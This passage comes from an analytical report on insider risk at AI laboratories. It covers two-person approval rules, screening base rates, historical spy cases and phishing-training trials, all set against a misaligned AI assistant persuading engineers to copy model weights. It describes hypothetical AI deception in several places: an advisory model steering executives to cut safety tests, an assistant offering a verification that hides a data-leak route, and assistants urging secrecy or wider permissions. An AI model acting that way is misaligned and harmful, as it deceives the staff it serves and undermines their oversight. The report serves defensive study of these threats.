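Engineers have dealt with this problem since at least 1983, when Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* proposed five levels of dependence for estimating errors in nuclear power plants. Each level has a formula for the chance of a second failure after a first, which corresponds to a particular value of *r*. For low dependence, for example, the formula (1 + 19*p*)/20 equals *p* + 0.05(1 − *p*), so *r* is 0.05. The table applies these formulas to persuasion for *p* = 1 percent and *p* = 25 percent. The second value is close to the average in Levy and colleagues' survey of eight researchers.

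| Dependence | Chance that the second person gives way after the first | *r* | Both give way, per 10,000 attempts, at *p* = 1% | Both give way, per 10,000 attempts, at *p* = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *p* | 0 | 1 | 625 |
| Low | (1 + 19*p*)/20 | 0.05 | 6 | 719 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*p*)/7 | 0.14 | 15 | 893 |
| High | (1 + *p*)/2 | 0.5 | 50.5 | 1,563 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 100 | 2,500 |

All these inputs are illustrative. Swain and Guttmann were modeling operators who misread gauges or leave valves open, and analysts choose the level by judgment. The persuasion experiments described earlier cannot supply a value for *r* because their participants decided alone.

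The formula still implies that when *p* is small, adding the second person divides the risk by at most 1/*r*. At *r* = 0.1, the laboratory can be at most ten times safer than with one approver, however well it trains both people. Training lowers the risk by lowering *p*, but the laboratory has to lower *r* for the second person to reduce the risk by a larger factor. If *p* is as high as 25 percent, the rule gives little protection even with perfect independence, since both people would give way about once in 16 attempts.

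A laboratory could try to measure *r* with mock requests, but it would need many of them. With 1,000 bad requests and *p* = 1 percent, it should expect both people to approve about one request if *r* is 0.1, and about one-tenth of a request if *r* is zero, so it could easily see none either way. Harder tests, in which more people make mistakes, would yield more data, but the correlation might be different for easier requests.

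### Why two people give way together

The approvers can make correlated decisions even if they never talk to each other and each makes up her own mind. Suppose nine out of ten arguments that an AI system produces convince nobody, while the tenth has a 10 percent chance of convincing each person. Each approver's overall chance of being convinced is still 1 percent. But both are convinced in 10 of every 10,000 attempts, because they both hear the same strong argument. This corresponds to an *r* of about 0.09.

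An AI system can also give different people different reasons for the same conclusion. In one of Levy and colleagues' invented scenarios, a laboratory's chief executive, chief technology officer and board chair all take advice from the same model, called Oracle. For months, Oracle points out to the technology officer whenever a safety requirement has slowed down engineering, and it tells the chair that fears of an AI takeover are science fiction. It then warns the chief executive that a competitor, which is actually several months behind, is about to overtake them, and she proposes cutting the safety tests short. The other two agree easily, partly because each takes their colleagues' agreement as confirmation, although all of it comes from Oracle.

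Shared summaries have a similar effect with less effort. If the assistant writes the one page that both approvers read, both miss anything it leaves out. Asking it how to verify the request may not help either. In another scenario, a coding assistant suggests that an engineer compare a file's digital fingerprint with the one from the company's build system. The match reassures him, but the comparison can't show that the file also opens an extra route for data to leave the sandbox. A second engineer who ran the same check would be reassured too.

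The first approver can also mislead the second. If the engineer sincerely believes that the copy is right, she will argue for it, and her colleague may trust her more than he trusts the assistant. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* warns managers of a "halo effect", in which they assume that well-liked employees are trustworthy. Approvers are probably prone to the same mistake. A junior analyst who has to refuse her own manager's request is also a weaker check than an equal would be, though the Air Force's conditions for a two-person team don't mention rank.

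Shared culture can also weaken a two-person rule, though more slowly. Colleagues who share an office, a deadline and a view of which rules matter may find the same excuse convincing, as the missile officers at Malmstrom did when they shared test answers. In a more extreme case, two bodyguards of the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi shot her together in October 1984. Both were Sikhs who wanted revenge for the army's assault on the Golden Temple that June, so having a second guard did not protect her.

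Finally, each person may rely on the other's check. The engineer approves quickly because a colleague will review the request after her, and the colleague approves quickly because she has already reviewed it. Together they may give the request less scrutiny than one careful person would have.

### Can adding people make security worse?

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, based a broader argument partly on this last problem. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts called for more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could make the sites less secure.

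His first reason was common-mode error, another name for common-cause failure. Sagan compared guards to aircraft engines. A spare engine helps if another one stops, but every additional engine can catch fire and destroy the aircraft. Similarly, every additional guard might be working for the attackers. The second reason was social shirking, which means making less effort because one thinks others will do the job. The third was overcompensation, which means taking greater risks because one feels better protected. A laboratory would overcompensate if it added a second approver and then, relying on that check, gave many more people access to the weights.

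*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) accepts Sagan's warning but objects to his numbers. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a lone guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard makes everyone on the force 15 percentage points less effective. If the guards succeed or fail independently, two guards stop an attack 84 percent of the time, three stop it 83 percent of the time, five stop it only 56 percent of the time, and six never stop it. But if each new guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, protection rises to about 92 percent with five guards and then declines only slowly. Bunn notes that there was no public data on how effectiveness actually changes as guards are added. He considers the second version more plausible because people with experience of guarding facilities around the world use large guard forces.

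Bunn added that a larger staff can make insiders easier to control, because a very small staff may not have enough people for a two-person rule. An AI laboratory faces the same constraint if it needs two approvers at all hours, which takes more than eight people. The rule therefore increases the number of people with critical access, although it also prevents any of them from acting alone.

Other specialists disagreed about what the argument showed. Ghaffarzadegan (2008) tested it in a computer simulation in *How a System Backfires* and summarized the replies in an earlier version of the paper. Apostolakis doubted that extra guards count as redundancy, because a single guard may not be able to do the whole job. Yellman thought Sagan had overemphasized the pitfalls. Carroll thought the most important effect of redundancy was that it makes people feel safe.

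In the simulation, managers hire guards until security reaches the level they want. Security rises at first but falls before it reaches that level, because more infiltrators join the force while the managers' capacity to supervise guards stays the same. Shirking makes the decline worse. Overcompensation doesn't cause a decline by itself, but it leaves the system more vulnerable to infiltrators. The simulation is built on Sagan's hypotheses, so it can show what follows from them but not whether they are true. The result also suggests expanding supervision along with the guard force.

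There is still little evidence from real cases. In CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), the transcript of a panel at Stanford, Sagan recalled that the exchange had made him and Bunn realize how little good empirical work existed on insiders. The Academy's guide, which the two men wrote later, cites a database in which guards committed 41 percent of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities. That figure shows that guards can be a serious threat, but we can't tell whether they steal more often than their colleagues without knowing what share of the staff were guards.

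Sagan's argument applies only partly to approvers. An infiltrated guard can help the attackers, whereas an approver who has given way can't authorize a copy as long as a colleague refuses. But his point about shirking applies directly. Suppose a careful engineer working alone has a 1 percent chance of giving way. With *r* = 0.1, a pair is safer than she is only if each member's own chance is below about 6.4 percent. A second approver would have to make people much more careless before the rule did harm, but a bored team that approves dozens of routine requests a day might become that careless.

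### Making the second check independent

The most promising remedy is to give the two people separate information. The engineer can hear the assistant's case, while her colleague receives only the request and looks up the owner of the backup site in a register that the assistant can't edit. He records his answer before he sees her reasons. The Air Force does something similar when a maintenance team checks a seal's number with someone at another site. According to rough estimates in the handbook by Swain and Guttmann, a checker who uses written materials for a routine check misses another person's mistake about one time in ten. That falls to about one time in a hundred if she takes an active part, such as by making her own measurement.

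This takes time. If the laboratory handles 1,000 requests a year, a two-minute glance at each takes about 33 hours in total, while a 20-minute check takes about 333. It also works better for facts than for judgments, because a person can look up who owns a site in a register but can't look up whether a safety program is worth continuing.

Giving each approver a different company's AI model is cheaper, and it should help if only one of the models is misaligned. But the second model needs access to the original documents. In preliminary tests by Levy and colleagues, language models were generally good at spotting manipulation on factual questions when they could see the source material, but failed when they couldn't. Models trained on similar data may also share blind spots, and one AI system may be able to persuade another. Using different models also doesn't protect against a human attacker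 who sends both approvers the same forged message.

Choosing the two approvers at random also reduces the risk that comes from having a large pool of approvers. Suppose any two of 20 qualified people can approve a copy, and an AI system approaches all of them with an independent 1 percent chance of swaying each. The chance that at least two give way is about 1.7 percent, almost 170 times the risk for one fixed pair. That is the risk if the persuaded people can find each other and approve the request together. If a computer chooses the two approvers at random, the chance that both have given way falls back to 1 in 10,000. This protection disappears if someone can withdraw a refused request and resubmit it until two persuaded people are chosen, so a refusal must also apply to any resubmission. Random pairing also does little about correlation between approvers, because everyone in the pool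 may use the same assistant.

The computer may not select the person best able to judge a request, and a partner from another team may not know enough to detect a wrong action. So the pool should contain only people who could judge any request they might be given.

A delay gives other people time to notice a mistake. If a copy can't start until 24 hours after approval and the whole security team is notified, a colleague who knows that the backup site belongs to someone else can speak up. The delay helps the two approvers less, because a belief the assistant planted is unlikely to disappear overnight, especially if the assistant keeps talking to them. Limiting data speed can have a similar effect without a waiting period. At 100 megabits per second, for example, a one-terabyte file takes about 22 hours to send, and the company can stop the transfer before it finishes.

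The delay is a drawback when the current storage really is about to fail. An exception for emergencies would solve that problem but give a persuader a reason to invent an emergency. A laboratory could let one person act alone in an emergency to stop a transfer or revoke someone's access, and still require two people and the full delay to send weights anywhere new. A backup site that it has checked in advance would cover most real emergencies.

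A third approver from another organization, such as an outside auditor, is the strongest of these remedies against a shared culture or a shared boss. Bunn mentions that Russia's nuclear weapons guard forces use a three-man rule, though he doesn't say that the third man comes from another organization. The Air Force's arrangement at allied bases is closer to this remedy, because an American custody agent or guard stays with the weapons until their authorized release, even when a host-country pilot has the authority to vouch for people who enter the area.

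The benefit of adding a third person depends on how independent that person is. With *p* = 1 percent and *r* = 0.1, two approvers both give way in about 11 of every 10,000 attempts. An independent third person with the same *p* would reduce that to about 11 in a million. A third person from the same office, whose decision depends on the second person's in the same way as the second's depends on the first's, would reduce it only to about 1.2 in 10,000. If the third check made all three people less careful, so that each had a 5 percent chance of giving way, almost all of that smaller benefit would disappear. An outsider also needs to see confidential information to judge a request, which gives an attacker one more person to approach.

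Every additional approver also blocks some requests that should go through. If each person independently refuses 5 percent of sound requests by mistake, one approver wrongly blocks 50 out of 1,000, two block about 98, and three block about 143. Most of those requests will succeed after someone explains them again, but explaining takes time, and employees who get used to arguing past refusals will be harder to distinguish from someone an AI has persuaded. A laboratory can tolerate three approvers, separate information and a day's delay for the few transfers a year that send weights to a new place. If it demands the same for every routine code change, its staff will soon look for ways around the rule.

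## Can insider-risk programs notice someone who has been persuaded?

Extra approvers help only once somebody has asked for something dangerous. An insider-risk program is meant to detect a problem earlier, ideally while a person with critical access is still making up her mind. Unlike nuclear certification, which covers a limited number of posts, it usually covers an organization's whole staff and relies more on computer records than on medical ones. Its designers mostly had thieves, spies and saboteurs in mind, and an engineer persuaded by an AI assistant may not resemble any of them.

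### How a program works

*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) explains in more detail what belongs under each of its three headings: measures before trust, measures during trust, and foundations.

Employers rely mainly on vetting before they trust someone. They check an applicant's identity documents, criminal record, education and work history, and may also look for large debts, psychological vulnerabilities or links to hostile groups. Some personality traits, such as narcissism and psychopathy, are associated with a slightly higher risk of insider behavior. But most known insiders turned against their organization after they joined.

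Once someone has access, the employer can keep checking public records. The US government now does this continuously for people with security clearances, so a security office can learn of an arrest within days instead of at the next reinvestigation. These databases record things like debts and court cases, so they don't show whether someone has changed their mind.

Activity monitoring addresses the problem more directly. User behavior analytics software learns what each employee normally does on the network and flags departures, such as a night-time download from a project she doesn't work on. Data loss prevention tools look for sensitive files leaving the network. Both can detect an unusual act whatever the motive, but approving copies is the engineer's job, so one more approval may look normal.

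Organizations also rely on colleagues to raise concerns confidentially, and on support for employees in trouble, which security practitioners call aftercare. Bunn and Sagan's guide for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences cites a study of computer sabotage in critical infrastructure, in which 92 percent of the cases followed a bad event at work, such as a dismissal, a dispute or a demotion. Bunn and Sagan think employers can reduce the resentment behind such cases quite cheaply, for example by acting on complaints and dealing with bullying managers. An AI system can persuade an employee who has no grievance, so these measures probably prevent less persuasion than sabotage. But support also gives an employee with doubts someone other than the assistant to talk to.

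Insider-risk programs are built on governance and culture. Governance includes bringing scattered information together. For example, the personnel department may know that an engineer has fallen out with her manager, while the IT department knows that she has asked for new permissions, and neither fact means much alone.

### How good is the evidence?

Martin and Mercer call the evidence on insider risk "flimsy". Martin has little reason to belittle the field, since he used to run the British government's center for protective security and was later Parliament's director of security. Much of the practice rests on custom, and practitioners still struggle to find signs that reliably predict who will become an insider. Martin and Mercer recommend observational studies and experiments to identify what matters.

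Good evidence is hard to collect because the most skillful insiders may never be caught. Known cases therefore overrepresent careless insiders, and an organization that finds no insiders may wrongly conclude that it has none. PNNL's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Insider Threat Mitigation* (2026), a report from a US national laboratory, also lists scarce data among the difficulties of detecting insiders at nuclear sites. It suggests that AI could monitor continuously and find patterns that people miss. That may help, but software trained on past cases will have many examples of theft and very few of people persuaded by an AI.

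In September 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) revised its *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* for the first time since 2020 and added a section on AI. According to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026), the section warns that insiders could corrupt training data, alter a model or leak information through unapproved AI tools, and that outsiders could deceive employees with AI-written messages or deepfakes. It advises organizations to train employees in using AI, secure the tools they already have, classify sensitive data and review the agreements that govern AI systems. The guide also recommends a governance group that includes security, personnel, IT, legal and privacy staff.

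SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) welcomes the guide's material on deception but finds its AI section narrow, because it omits the risk from AI systems that work inside an organization with their own permissions. The section therefore wouldn't cover the engineer's assistant if it were misaligned, because it would be a deceiver inside the company, with access the company gave it.

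ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues Updated Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* reports that an effective program should work directly with people who may be moving toward harmful behavior and intervene before an incident. This part of CISA's guide applies well to people who are being persuaded. Early intervention is especially important when the harm is permanent. The guide cites research that puts the average time to contain an insider incident at 81 days, while copying a model's weights might take less than a day.

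### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Even a good test for insiders works poorly when insiders are rare. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) explained this with an imaginary agency with 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies, so the base rate (the share of employees who are spies) is 1 in 1,000.

The agency gives everyone a polygraph test with an accuracy index of 0.90, which means that if we picked one spy and one loyal employee at random, the spy would get the more suspicious result 90 percent of the time. This is more accurate than the Council thought real polygraph screening could be. The agency must still choose how suspicious a result has to be before someone fails.

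| | Strict threshold | Lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | 0.5% | 4.9% |

With the strict threshold, the agency catches most of the spies but has to investigate about 200 loyal employees for each one. With the lenient threshold, it accuses few loyal people and misses eight of the ten spies. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *s* is the share of spies who fail and *f* is the share of loyal employees who fail, the chance that a person who fails is a spy is

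*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

With the strict threshold, *s* is 80 percent and *f* is 16 percent. False alarms far outnumber correct ones because 16 percent of 9,990 people is about 1,600, while 80 percent of ten is eight.

The National Research Council found that the base rate affects the ratio of false alarms to correct ones much more than the test's accuracy or threshold does. It added that the same limits apply to any other method of similar accuracy, which would include software that scores employees' behavior. A second test for those who fail the first could help. If its errors were independent of the first test's, the strict threshold would leave about 6 spies among some 260 suspects. But the Council found no serious research on combining tests in this way.

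The Council thought polygraphs might still deter spying or prompt confessions, as long as people believed they worked. But it advised federal agencies not to rely on them to catch spies. In 2006, the Energy Department stopped using polygraphs to screen employees without a specific cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

Persuasion by AI may have a very different base rate from spying. Recruiting a spy takes effort and usually works on few people, but one AI assistant can talk to the whole staff. The eight researchers surveyed by Levy and colleagues estimated the added risk of a harmful decision at around 25 percentage points. If a quarter of the people with critical access had been persuaded, and a test for persuasion were as good as the Council's hypothetical polygraph, about 63 percent of those who failed it would be true cases.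 If only 1 in 100 had been persuaded, about 5 percent would be. Nobody has a test that good or knows the base rate, which could rise quickly after the company installs a new model.

False alarms are easier to handle when few people are tested. Among 50 people, the strict threshold would produce about eight false alarms, and a laboratory could have a careful conversation with each person flagged. But repeating the test every month would produce nearly 100 false alarms a year, or about two per person, and employees would soon dread the test or ignore it.

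### The spy whom nobody checked

Robert Hanssen, an FBI counterintelligence agent, spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 until his arrest in 2001. He betrayed dozens of people secretly helping the United States, at least three of whom were executed. In *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003), the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General examined how he had escaped notice for so long.

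Robert Hanssen's private life would have reassured most investigators. He had six children, attended Mass every day, and held strongly anti-Communist views. He didn't drink heavily, gamble or use drugs. The FBI had few chances to learn more, because in 25 years it reinvestigated his background only once and never asked him to take a polygraph test or disclose his finances.

At work, however, he repeatedly broke security rules, and people noticed. He gave a Soviet defector sensitive information during a debriefing. His colleagues concluded that they couldn't trust him with secrets and tried informally to limit what he saw. Somebody told a supervisor, but nobody wrote it down. Later he broke into colleagues' computers, grew nervous, and reported the break-in himself, saying he had done it to demonstrate a security flaw. The FBI accepted this explanation. When technicians found that he had tried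 to install password-breaking software, he said he wanted to connect a color printer. The technicians documented the incident, but no record of it reached his personnel or security file.

The bureau's case database could also have exposed him. He searched it for his own name and address to see whether he was under investigation. The system could log such searches, but the FBI reviewed the logs only after an allegation of wrongdoing.

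In 1990, Robert Hanssen's brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, heard that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash. He reported this and other suspicions to a supervisor. The two men later remembered the conversation very differently, but the DOJ Office of the Inspector General believed that the supervisor had heard enough to follow up. The supervisor dismissed the concern, partly because no rule required him to pass it on and no office collected such reports. When the FBI searched for a mole in the 1990s, it spent years investigating an innocent CIA officer.

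The pattern in these events is easy to see now that we know Hanssen was a spy. Other agents surely mishandled documents too, and most of them weren't spies. But the FBI didn't need to guess at his loyalty to act on what it knew. A written record of his violations would have been enough to restrict his access, which would have limited the damage whatever his motives.

The bureau was slow to fix some of these weaknesses. Route Fifty's *Auditors give FBI tech fixes mixed marks* (2007) describes a follow-up review in which the inspector general found that system security had improved since the case, but that some improvements were still incomplete or missing.

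### Warnings that everyone heard

Hanssen hid what he was doing, so we can learn little from his case about whether an organization would notice a sincere believer. Bunn and Sagan describe a closer case, that of Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist who killed thirteen people at Fort Hood, Texas, in November 2009. For years he had openly defended suicide bombing to colleagues and superiors, and the FBI had intercepted his emails to a radical cleric.

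According to Amy Zegart's account, which Bunn and Sagan rely on, people failed to act for several ordinary reasons. Removing an officer took a lot of work, and the army was short of psychiatrists. Detailed files stayed at each base and were destroyed when an officer moved on, while the evaluations that followed him were all positive. His colleagues knew he would soon transfer to another base, where others would have to deal with him. Some also feared that disciplining a Muslim officer for his opinions would look like discrimination. Two offices of a terrorism task force each believed the other was watching his emails.

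Similar pressures could operate at an AI laboratory, though the beliefs would be much less alarming. A respected researcher says at lunch that the company has no right to confine its model. Her colleagues like her, her project is behind schedule, and many people at the lab take the moral status of AI seriously. Reporting her would seem disloyal and perhaps absurd. In most cases her colleagues would be right to leave her alone, because the opinion by itself isn't evidence of manipulation. A report would make more sense if she also said she might have to do something about it.

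In the study of computer sabotage that Bunn and Sagan cite, 97 percent of the insiders had worried supervisors or coworkers with their behavior before they attacked. That figure doesn't show how well such behavior identifies saboteurs, because it leaves out employees who behaved the same way and never sabotaged anything. If 20 percent of ordinary employees also worry a colleague at some point, then in an organization with 10 saboteurs among 10,000 people, only about one in 200 of those who attracted concern would be a saboteur, a result similar to the strict polygraph's.

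False alarms also wear people down. In 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at the Y-12 nuclear site in Tennessee and reached a building that held enough uranium for thousands of weapons. They set off several alarms, but a new detection system was producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and some of the cameras that guards needed to check the alarms had been broken for months. Nobody came until the protesters had been hammering on the wall for some time. If a laboratory flags every odd conversation with an AI assistant, its security staff could stop reading the flags.

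### What changes when the person is sincere?

Many of the clues that counterintelligence officers look for come from hiding a guilty secret. Hanssen, for example, kept as much as $100,000 in cash at a time in a gym bag in his closet. An engineer who has been persuaded, and sincerely believes they are doing the right thing, leaves no such clues because they have no guilty secret to hide.

A polygraph would do no better. If an examiner asks the deceived engineer whether she has ever sent company secrets to an unauthorized person, she will say no and believe it. The convinced engineer can also say no truthfully until she acts. She may be nervous during the test, but that wouldn't distinguish her from the many people who are nervous with nothing to hide.

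Deterrence is also weaker, because it relies on would-be insiders fearing detection. A deceived engineer doesn't know there is anything to detect, and a convinced one may accept the consequences, as Blake Lemoine did when he published his conversations with Google's chatbot.

Sincerity does give the defender one advantage. Martin and Mercer help explain it by comparing insiders on how deliberate they are, how far someone else directs them, how well they conceal what they do, when they turned, and how much access they have. It is hard for monitoring tools to detect someone who acts deliberately and in secret, but the deceived engineer does neither. Somebody could ask her why she chose this backup site and who suggested it. Hanssen lied about a printer when asked a similar question, but the engineer would probably answer that the assistant recommended the site. A company can put such questions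 on the request form and have someone check the answers.

This works less well if the assistant has told her to keep quiet about its role. She might agree if it gave a plausible reason, such as avoiding a panic about the failing storage. Advice to conceal something from colleagues is therefore itself a warning sign, and she can recognize it without knowing whether the rest of the advice is sound.

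### Signals that might still work

The National Research Council contrasted polygraph screening with the investigation of a known crime, where perhaps half of the suspects are guilty, so a positive result is much more likely to be correct. A laboratory can get some of the same benefit by examining unusual acts instead of trying to judge everyone's state of mind.

Access requests are a good place to start. A laboratory might receive 1,000 requests to copy weights in a year, including 20 that name a destination it has never used, one of which is the result of manipulation. Checking all 20 thoroughly would find the bad request with 19 unnecessary checks, compared with about 200 for each spy with the strict polygraph. But an attacker who learns the rule will try to use an approved destination, so the laboratory also has to watch for changes to the list of approved sites.

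Requests for new permissions deserve the same attention, especially when they would benefit an AI system. Martin and Mercer warn that an AI might persuade a manager to widen its access by claiming that it can't do its work otherwise. Each extension may look reasonable on its own, so a reviewer needs the whole history to see how far the permissions have grown.

Departures from procedure can also reveal persuasion, whatever the reason for them. An approver might skip an independent check, call something an emergency or ask to leave a particular colleague out. Most departures are harmless shortcuts, but if the company records each one, it can see whether the same person, project or assistant appears repeatedly. The FBI could not do this with Hanssen's violations.

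The most distinctive evidence is the record of what the assistant said. Counterintelligence investigators rarely have a transcript of the recruiter's words, but a company that runs its own assistant can keep all of the assistant's messages. It can search for messages that urge an employee to use her critical access, discourage her from checking a claim or ask her to keep something quiet. The assistant's messages are a better target for monitoring than the employee's, because the company can look for manipulation without judging her opinions.

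Investigators can also use logs to find patterns that no single employee would see. An engineer may find nothing odd in an assistant's remark that a security rule is outdated. But if the assistant has made similar remarks to 15 of the 20 people who could vote to drop the rule, an investigator should find out why. The reason may simply be that the rule is outdated. Having one assistant advise everyone weakens a two-person rule, but it also means that a persuasion campaign would leave traces in many conversations.

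The volume of messages makes persuasion harder to detect. If 50 people each receive 40 messages from an AI assistant on 250 working days, they receive 500,000 messages a year. A filter that wrongly flags one in 1,000 would produce 500 false alarms, or two every working day. One security officer might be able to review those for 50 people, but not for a company of 5,000. The filter would also be bad at catching gradual persuasion, because each message could look like ordinary help.

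Many organizations are far from having such records. FedScoop's *Why federal agencies need to rethink trusted access*, an opinion piece by a security company executive, cites a US defense agency's bulletin in which 44 percent of the organizations surveyed could see little or nothing of what their AI agents were doing. Company logs also miss what an employee discusses with an AI on her own phone, as well as any calls from a human attacker.

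The assistant must not be able to edit the logs or read what investigators write about it. Hanssen found the FBI's search for the mole by looking through a database he could use for his ordinary work. An AI system that can search all of a company's documents might find a similar investigation much faster. If a second AI reads the logs, it should preferably be from another vendor. Martin and Mercer suggest having models from different vendors check one another's output, which they compare to colleagues noticing when a coworker goes wrong.

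### Should people report close relationships with AI?

A 2017 directive from the Director of National Intelligence already requires US officials with security clearances to report continuing ties with foreign nationals that involve affection, personal obligation or intimacy. They have to report these ties even when there is no reason to think the friend is a spy, because affection and obligation can give someone influence over a person with secrets. Reporting lets the security office give advice before that influence becomes a problem.

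The same reasoning could apply to an employee who talks to an AI companion every night and feels that she owes it something. No agency or AI laboratory appears to have announced a rule requiring her to report this, although internal security rules are often confidential.

Copying the foreign-contact rule would be difficult. A security office can look up a foreign friend's employer and family, but it learns very little from the name of a chatbot that millions of people use. Almost everyone at an AI laboratory talks to AI systems all day, so the rule would need to define a close relationship. If the definition were broad enough for 20 of 50 people to report one, the office would hardly know whom to worry about. If it were narrow, it would mostly cover people who find the subject embarrassing and so have a strong reason to say nothing.

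A rule about events would probably work better. Employees could report that an AI system had asked them to keep something from a colleague, urged them to use their access in an unusual way or appealed to them to put loyalty to it above their duties at work. Such events should be rare enough to investigate, and employees wouldn't have to describe their feelings. They are more likely to report them if the company first checks the AI system, not the employee. The company also needs an office that must follow up, or a report may be ignored, as the one from Robert Hanssen's brother-in-law was.

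A rule requiring employees to report specific events depends on their noticing those events, so it would miss much of what an AI assistant does when it manipulates someone gradually. It would also miss an employee so attached to the assistant that she wants to protect it. Her friends might notice the attachment, but asking them to report it would create the kind of suspicion that makes people hide it.

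### Security at AI laboratories in late 2026

AI laboratories have become much more worried about spies. The Wall Street Journal, in a report carried by Mint, describes training sessions at OpenAI that include the story of a spy who brings a child to a playground, befriends an employee there and asks about the employee's work. Other sessions cover strangers who offer money, eavesdrop in cafés or attempt seduction. OpenAI tells its staff not to wear the company's logo outside the office and to wipe whiteboards after use. Anthropic and Google have given their employees similar warnings.

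The reported scenarios all involve human outsiders who want secrets. They would help an engineer recognize a spy at a playground, but not an AI assistant that already has the secrets and is trying to get her approval.

On October 13, 2026, federal agents arrested an engineer at OpenAI on a charge of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. The charge is unproven. His lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" and pointed out that prosecutors had charged him only under a law on recording, not with stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign government. According to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, a court filing alleges that he also used the company's internal AI tool to find documents about executives' foreign travel and learn who was likely to attend certain meetings.

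If the allegations are true, this would be a traditional insider case, with a deliberate act and a hidden device. The insider would have used the AI tool to search quickly, without being persuaded by it. The allegation suggests that records of employees' AI use could be useful to investigators, though it leaves open whether anyone at the company noticed the searches at the time.

Reuters also spoke to five people familiar with OpenAI's security, who said that anyone with access to the company's code could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work, because most of the code was in one shared repository. Three people said that the company had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools, including its sandboxes, and that employees often modified these tools without security testing. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories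 with strict controls, that the shared one doesn't contain model weights, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. One person said that in August a senior executive had moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work.

Broad access makes theft easier and insider monitoring harder. If an engineer may read almost everything, monitoring software has trouble telling which of her searches are unusual. Changes to a sandbox are an even bigger concern, because an AI assistant could suggest one that weakens it, and an employee who changes such tools every week would have little reason to hesitate.

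Some OpenAI staff raised security concerns with the company's leaders and board even before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Several came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. OpenAI says that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the program is working. Whichever account is fairer, employees who believe their warnings are ignored are less likely to report a colleague's odd request or strange advice from the company's own model.

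## Can training, verification and limits on AI contact protect them?

An insider-risk program can detect persuasion only after it has begun. A laboratory can also try to keep persuasion from working by training the engineer to resist manipulation, having her verify requests, and keeping AI out of some of her decisions.

### Lessons from phishing

There don't seem to be any field trials yet of training against AI persuasion at work. Several large trials have tested training against phishing, in which attackers send fake messages to get people to click a link or reveal a password. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the most careful, which took place in 2023 at UC San Diego Health, a large medical center.

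The medical center sent 19,789 employees one simulated phishing email a month for eight months, using ten different messages. It randomly assigned the employees to five groups. Employees in the control group who clicked on the link saw an error page. In the other four groups, the link opened a training page with either written tips or an interactive exercise. For two of these groups, the training referred to the specific email they had just fallen for.

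Employees in the training groups failed only 1.7 percentage points less often than those in the control group. The choice of email mattered much more. Fewer than 2 percent of recipients clicked on a fake notice about an Outlook password, while 31 percent clicked on one about vacation policy. By the end of the study, 56 percent of employees had clicked at least once. The medical center required an annual security course, and people who had just taken it were about as likely to click as those who had taken it many months before.

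Such a small improvement would barely hinder an attacker who needs only one person. In a typical simulation, about 10 percent of employees clicked. If 50 people each receive one email and decide independently, the chance that at least one clicks is 99.5 percent. If the click rate falls to 8.3 percent, the chance is still 98.7 percent.

This is partly because employees mostly didn't read the training material. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24 percent of them. Those who finished an interactive exercise had about 19 percent lower odds of failing later than those who didn't finish theirs, but careful people may be more likely to finish.

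Ho and colleagues describe an earlier randomized trial by Lain and colleagues, with 14,000 employees over 15 months, in which people who received training did worse than people who received none. In a smaller randomized follow-up, training helped slightly, but no more than emails that warned of consequences for future failures. The main benefit of training may therefore come from reminding people that phishing exists.

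A training exercise may even make some people more likely to click on another phishing email. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 17 phishing simulations on 19,341 university employees. People who clicked on one email had a 20 percent chance of clicking on the next, compared with 9 percent for everyone else. Most of this gap arose because some people are always more prone to click. But clicking and then seeing the training page also seemed to raise the chance of the next click by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points, perhaps because nothing bad had happened. This effect largely disappeared when the page explained the emotions or mental shortcuts that the email had exploited, or urged people to report such messages.

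*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) is more favorable to training. At an organization with over 1,300 employees, susceptibility to phishing fell by 52 percent within six to eight months of regular simulations and feedback. But the whole workforce took part, so there was no untrained group for comparison, and later emails may have been easier to spot. During hiring periods, new employees made up less than 10 percent of the workforce but accounted for about a quarter of the successful phishing attempts. A laboratory could therefore wait a few months before giving new employees critical access.

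Phishing is a reasonable model for a human attacker who uses AI to write messages, but a poor one for a misaligned assistant. A phishing email often contains a clue, such as an odd address, and the engineer usually loses nothing by ignoring the email. Her employer wants her to use the assistant, most of its advice is good, and ignoring it slows her down. At 40 messages a day, she would read about 5,000 in six months, and perhaps none would look wrong. The phishing trials can't show how well training would prepare her for a misaligned assistant, but they are a good reason not to rely on an annual course.

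### Warnings and rehearsal

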